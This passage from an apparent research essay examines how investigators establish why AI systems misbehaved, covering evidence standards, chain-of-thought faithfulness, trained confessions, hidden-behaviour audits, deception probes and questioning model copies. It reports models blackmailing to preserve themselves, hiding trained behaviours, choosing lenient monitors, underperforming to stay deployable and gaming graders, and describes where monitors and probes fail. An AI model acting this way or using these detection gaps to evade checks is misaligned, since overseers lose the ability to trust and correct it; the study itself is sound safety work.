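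Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar criticism in more technical detail. They complain that many studies lack control experiments, which would show whether a simpler explanation produces the same behaviour. The original shutdown study, for example, didn't adequately separate self-preservation from unclear instructions. They propose that researchers say which of three kinds of claim they are making:

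| Level | What it claims | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model does this, at this rate, in this setting | Monitoring and further investigation |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably causes harm in realistic settings | Limits on deployment, or regulation |
| Causal | This factor makes the model do it | Safety arguments that must hold in new situations |

The 86% blackmail rate is behavioural evidence. To show that the model blackmailed people in order to preserve itself, investigators need experiments that change the model's reasons and see whether its behaviour changes. The reward-seeking study comes much closer to meeting that standard, though for the narrower claim that the model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does.

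Even a behavioural rate can depend on how researchers measure it. Many studies use a language model as a judge to score answers. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers repeatedly, changing the judge and whether an answer exactly on the cut-off counted as misaligned. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference between two models in separate studies could therefore come entirely from the scoring.

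Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave much more widely. But when researchers trained a model on harmless statements of unpopular artistic taste instead, 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Researchers need to subtract a similar baseline from the misalignment rate before attributing the rest to the harmful examples.

Some people object that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more research to delay regulation. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify action, but say that researchers should still describe it as weak. This is sensible and fits how courts set standards of proof. Extra monitoring does little harm if the suspicion proves wrong, so it needs less evidence than withdrawing a widely used model. Researchers should be equally careful with reassuring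 explanations such as "the model was confused", which are also claims about causes.

### What a court could not do

Investigators can rerun an AI system a thousand times with a different motive, or give two copies of it opposite beliefs, which is a great advantage over a court trying a human defendant. But these experiments show why a model *tends* to act in a certain way, and a particular run may have a different cause. Even if laziness explains most of Kimi's shortcuts, one of them may have come from a misunderstanding. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* cites an analysis that describes an autonomous agent's randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened. The tendency usually matters more to a developer, because every copy of the model shares it, but a court deciding who should pay for a single accident may care more about the particular run.

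Jurors' lifetime of experience with human minds may mislead them about a language model. One part of its network could drive an action while another part represents the action as wrong, so whether the model "knew" might have no clear answer. Investigators try to avoid this difficulty by treating a motive as any simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. If the language model Kimi is lazy in this sense, it should take fewer shortcuts when there is less work, whether or not it feels anything like reluctance.

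Investigators could also test their methods on cases with known answers. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions an exercise in which a user owes a friend money, and two models each send money to the wrong account, whose address differs from the friend's by one letter. One model has secret instructions to divert the money. The other is trying to repay the friend, but the researchers have altered the address in its records. A good investigator should incriminate the first model and clear the second. Repeating the exercise with many such pairs would let researchers measure the error rate of model forensics, as black-box studies did for fingerprint examination.

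## Can an AI system's account of itself be used as testimony?

Anthropic relied too heavily on what its Claude models said they had believed, and so misjudged why they had attacked real companies. Jurors ask what a witness could have known and whether she has a reason to lie. For an AI system, the answers depend on which of three kinds of account it gives.

| Account | What it is evidence of | How it can mislead |
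|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, written before the act | What the model considered and sometimes planned | It may leave out what actually drove the act |
| Explanation given afterwards | What the model will admit, or can work out from the transcript | The model may invent reasons to fit the question |
| Reading of internal activity | Information inside the network, including things the model never wrote | The tool may react to something that merely resembles lying |

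### Reasoning written before the act

An investigator's questions can't have influenced a chain of thought, because the model wrote it before anyone was investigating. But the chain of thought may not reflect what drove the model's answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

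Those models are now obsolete, but the figures show that an admission can be much stronger evidence than silence. If a model mentions a hint 25% of the time when it has used one, and never when it hasn't, a mention proves that it used the hint. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which lowers a 50% probability that it used the hint only to 43%.

A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so its written reasoning might reveal more on tasks it can't do without writing out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitors can miss what influenced a model even on these tasks. The experiments covered harmless behaviour in fairly small models, so they don't show how often a monitor would miss something dangerous. The scoring also had a loophole, because a model could get full marks by listing every feature of the problem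 as an influence.

Reasoning can be useful to a monitor without being faithful. If a model writes that it will edit the tests because the user is in a hurry, a monitor can catch the cheating even if the hurry had nothing to do with it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore asks researchers to provide separate evidence that reasoning is faithful and that it is useful to a monitor. It adds that a monitor's success doesn't show that the reasoning helped if a rule that looks only at the final answer does equally well. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that faithful reasoning isn't enough unless a monitor can use it to catch dangerous behaviour.

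Written reasoning also seems to be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Training may contribute to this. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes reduced monitorability to badly chosen rewards and lists other possible causes, such as training a model against a monitor or accidentally letting the grader see the reasoning.

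### Explanations given afterwards

When Kimi K2.5 warned investors about a surveillance contract, it gave many motives at once. Tests by Aditya and Gerson showed that ethics mattered most, but it was not the motive the model cited most often.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to either an AI monitor or a human one. Models that chose the AI often gave efficiency and sparing people the burden as reasons, though the tool's description mentioned neither. The researchers then offered a junior, a senior and a lead human reviewer alongside the AI. Most reports went to the AI or the junior reviewer, and almost none to the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models preferred whichever monitor seemed most lenient. That is plausible, but most reports described minor matters, which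 people also tend to take to a junior colleague.

Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that a control model with no planted hidden behaviour, when questioned, confessed to sinister-sounding goals such as collecting data. The details of its confession came largely from the question. Detectives can produce the same kind of confession by revealing details of a crime to an innocent suspect.

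How strongly a confession indicates guilt depends on the model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports false-confession rates of 17.5% to 20% for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, but at most 2.5% for newer Qwen models. If guilty models of both kinds confessed equally often, the likelihood ratio of a confession would be at least seven times as high for Qwen as for Llama.

### Rewarding models for admissions

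OpenAI has tried to make confessions more reliable through training. After a model finishes a task, it writes a separate confession that states what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did so. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it earned on the task by cheating. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line that pays a culprit for turning himself in and lets him keep what he gained.

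A model is expected to confess honestly because that is easier than lying well. Suppose it can solve a programming problem properly 10% of the time but can fool the grader 50% of the time, so it learns to cheat. Denying this in its confession may also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a true confession can point to the exact trick, which is easy to check, so the judge should accept it more often.

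Barak and colleagues trained a model using a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in its answers. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but the accuracy of the confessions still rose to nearly 100%.

The confessions were less reliable about motives. In one test, the model learned that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Training appeared to make confessions on this test worse, mostly because in borderline cases the model admitted the act, giving wrong answers, but not the intent, staying under the limit. Models were also more likely to leave out a failure caused by confusion than one caused by intentional misbehaviour, presumably because a confused model has not detected the failure. A confession may also cover only what the developer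 thought to ask about, whereas a chain of thought can reveal unexpected problems.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a simpler method. Researchers trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, then instructed them to pursue a hidden harmful objective during another task. When interrogated, the trained models reliably revealed the objective. Their F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.98 out of 1, so each kind of error was at most about 5%. Models without the training lied and scored 0. But the hidden objective was in the models' instructions, so they only had to repeat what they had read. A goal that a model acquired in training might be much harder for it to describe.

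Models without such training rarely report themselves. When reporting was optional, Golchin and Wetter's four models reported only about 16% of the cases that an outside judge had flagged. When the researchers told the models that their evaluation depended on using the reporting tool, reports rose to 147% of the number of flagged cases, but the increase came entirely from reports of minor misbehaviour. No model reported any misbehaviour as serious, and in at least one case a model reported as minor something the judge considered serious.

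A model's honesty about failure can also vary by chance. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model 20 times by the same procedure to solve arithmetic puzzles, with rewards only for correct answers. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of their failures that they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. In another test, the only change was how the hardware grouped its calculations, which slightly alters rounding, and the admission rate still ranged from 19% to 85%. A developer who finds one model candid therefore can't assume the next will be, even if the training is nominally identical. An extra penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour after a failure made admissions more consistent, though the small models then solved fewer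 puzzles.

### Models trained not to confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite kind of training. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Many of the models confessed readily at first, so the researchers used an automated interrogator to draw out confessions, had another model rewrite them as answers that did not reveal the hidden behaviour, and trained the 56 models on the rewritten answers. After this training, the models confessed much less often.

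An investigating agent then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could do, besides hold a conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of plain text, outside a chat | 58.0% |
| Have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
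| Start many of the model's answers for it and let it finish them | 51.6% |
| Alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods avoid asking the model directly. The researchers had trained it to conceal its behaviour when answering as an assistant, and it apparently concealed less when continuing a document or playing the user. But these methods helped mainly with models that had acquired their behaviour from documents about it, and helped little with those that had learned from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession.

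Some of the successes in ordinary conversation also did not depend on a confession. A model that flatters people will flatter the investigator too, so the investigator can observe the behavior regardless of how the model describes itself.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, further trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. The researchers then asked the models to rate themselves on traits such as honesty and harmfulness. Sometimes the models did this indirectly, by answering an unrelated question in one language if they were harmless and another if they were harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating for bad traits rose from 0.04 to 0.53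 after the harmful training, then fell to 0.19 after retraining on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

These models may have some access to their own tendencies. Alternatively, the fine-tuning may have taught them to play a villain, and villains in stories often say that they are villains. In that case, the ratings would be roughly accurate without any self-examination.

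The retrained models give some reason for caution under either explanation. In the two smaller sizes, the self-ratings fell after retraining but harmful behaviour often remained. For the trivia models, the average self-rating dropped to 0.14 while average harmfulness was still 0.43, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the harmfulness score used only the worst of ten replies to each question. An investigator who relied on the self-ratings could have thought these models were safer than they were. Also, unlike a model with a secret goal, none of these models had a reason to hide what it was like.

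### Probes and the polygraph's problem

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a pattern in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To build a deception probe, researchers record activations from honest and dishonest examples and train the classifier to separate them. Apollo Research reported in 2025 that such a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold and, after correcting it, measured a detection rate of 73.2%.

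Gupta and colleagues tested two of Apollo's probes on honest text that resembles lying. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of replies when the model was sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's lines. They flagged less than 36% when the model was translating or paraphrasing someone else's lie. When the model answered as a medieval peasant who believed false things, one probe flagged 96% of replies and the other 4%. These results come from one model and may not apply to other probes.

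These probes seem to react to falsehood or role-play, which can come from a joke as well as a lie, just as a polygraph can react to fear. As with polygraphs, false alarms can also outnumber detected lies when lies are rare. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is a deliberate lie, and a probe catches 73% of lies but also flags 1% of honest replies. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged replies would be lies.

Probes are worse at detecting lies that a model tells because of its training than lies it was instructed to tell. Cooney and colleagues compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of lies and the percentage of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure.

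| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's type of probe | 85% | 52% |
| Probe applied when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Pattern of answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |

Another language model that read the trained models' reasoning as well as their answers scored 82%. This score overstates how well it detects lies in general, because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. They had little choice, since testing a lie detector requires known lies, and finding those already requires some way to detect lies.

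### Turning internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into words. It uses two copies of a model, trained together. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so the first copy learns to include it.

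This training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, so investigators need to check them, as they would a chain of thought. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers confirmed this with independent methods.

Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools that turn activity into text. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

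### Questioning copies

Investigators can put each question to a fresh copy of an AI system, so that no question affects the answer to the next. This is impossible with a human witness. Police should test an eyewitness's memory of a suspect only once, because the first test can affect the results of later ones.

If investigators give a copy of an AI system the full transcript of an incident, including the reasoning, the copy is in much the same position as the original. Barak and colleagues point out that a model confessing in the same session can draw on both the words of its earlier answer and the internal activity behind them. Without the transcript, a copy has no knowledge of the incident and can only predict what it would do in such a situation.

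Daniel exposed the two elders in the story of Susanna by asking them separately about a detail they hadn't agreed on. A similar method works on language models that make up facts. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues asked models the same question several times and found that a model was more likely to be inventing its answers if they differed in meaning. The method doesn't catch a false answer that the model has learned and gives every time.

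Agreement between copies of a model is weak corroboration. The copies share the same training, so if one learned a cover story there, the others did too. Suppose a model with a secret goal reveals it in 10% of interviews. The chance that it would deny the goal in all of 50 interviews is about 0.5%, so 50 denials would be strong evidence that it has no such goal. But if training has eliminated these slips, 50 denials are no stronger evidence than one, and an investigator can't tell from the denials alone whether this has happened.

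No published experiment seems to have questioned copies of a model separately to catch deliberate lies. The closest is the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which an agent could ask each model many questions in separate conversations. Using conversation alone, the agent still failed to identify the model's hidden behaviour in nearly two-thirds of its investigations.

Disagreement between copies is more useful than agreement. If copies with the same transcript give different reasons for the same act, an investigator knows not to rely on any single explanation and can try counterfactual tests. She can also ask about facts she can check independently. For example, she can ask an agent which files it changed before she mentions a server log showing that it changed three. If the agent says it changed only two, the log can expose the error, whether the agent was lying or mistaken.
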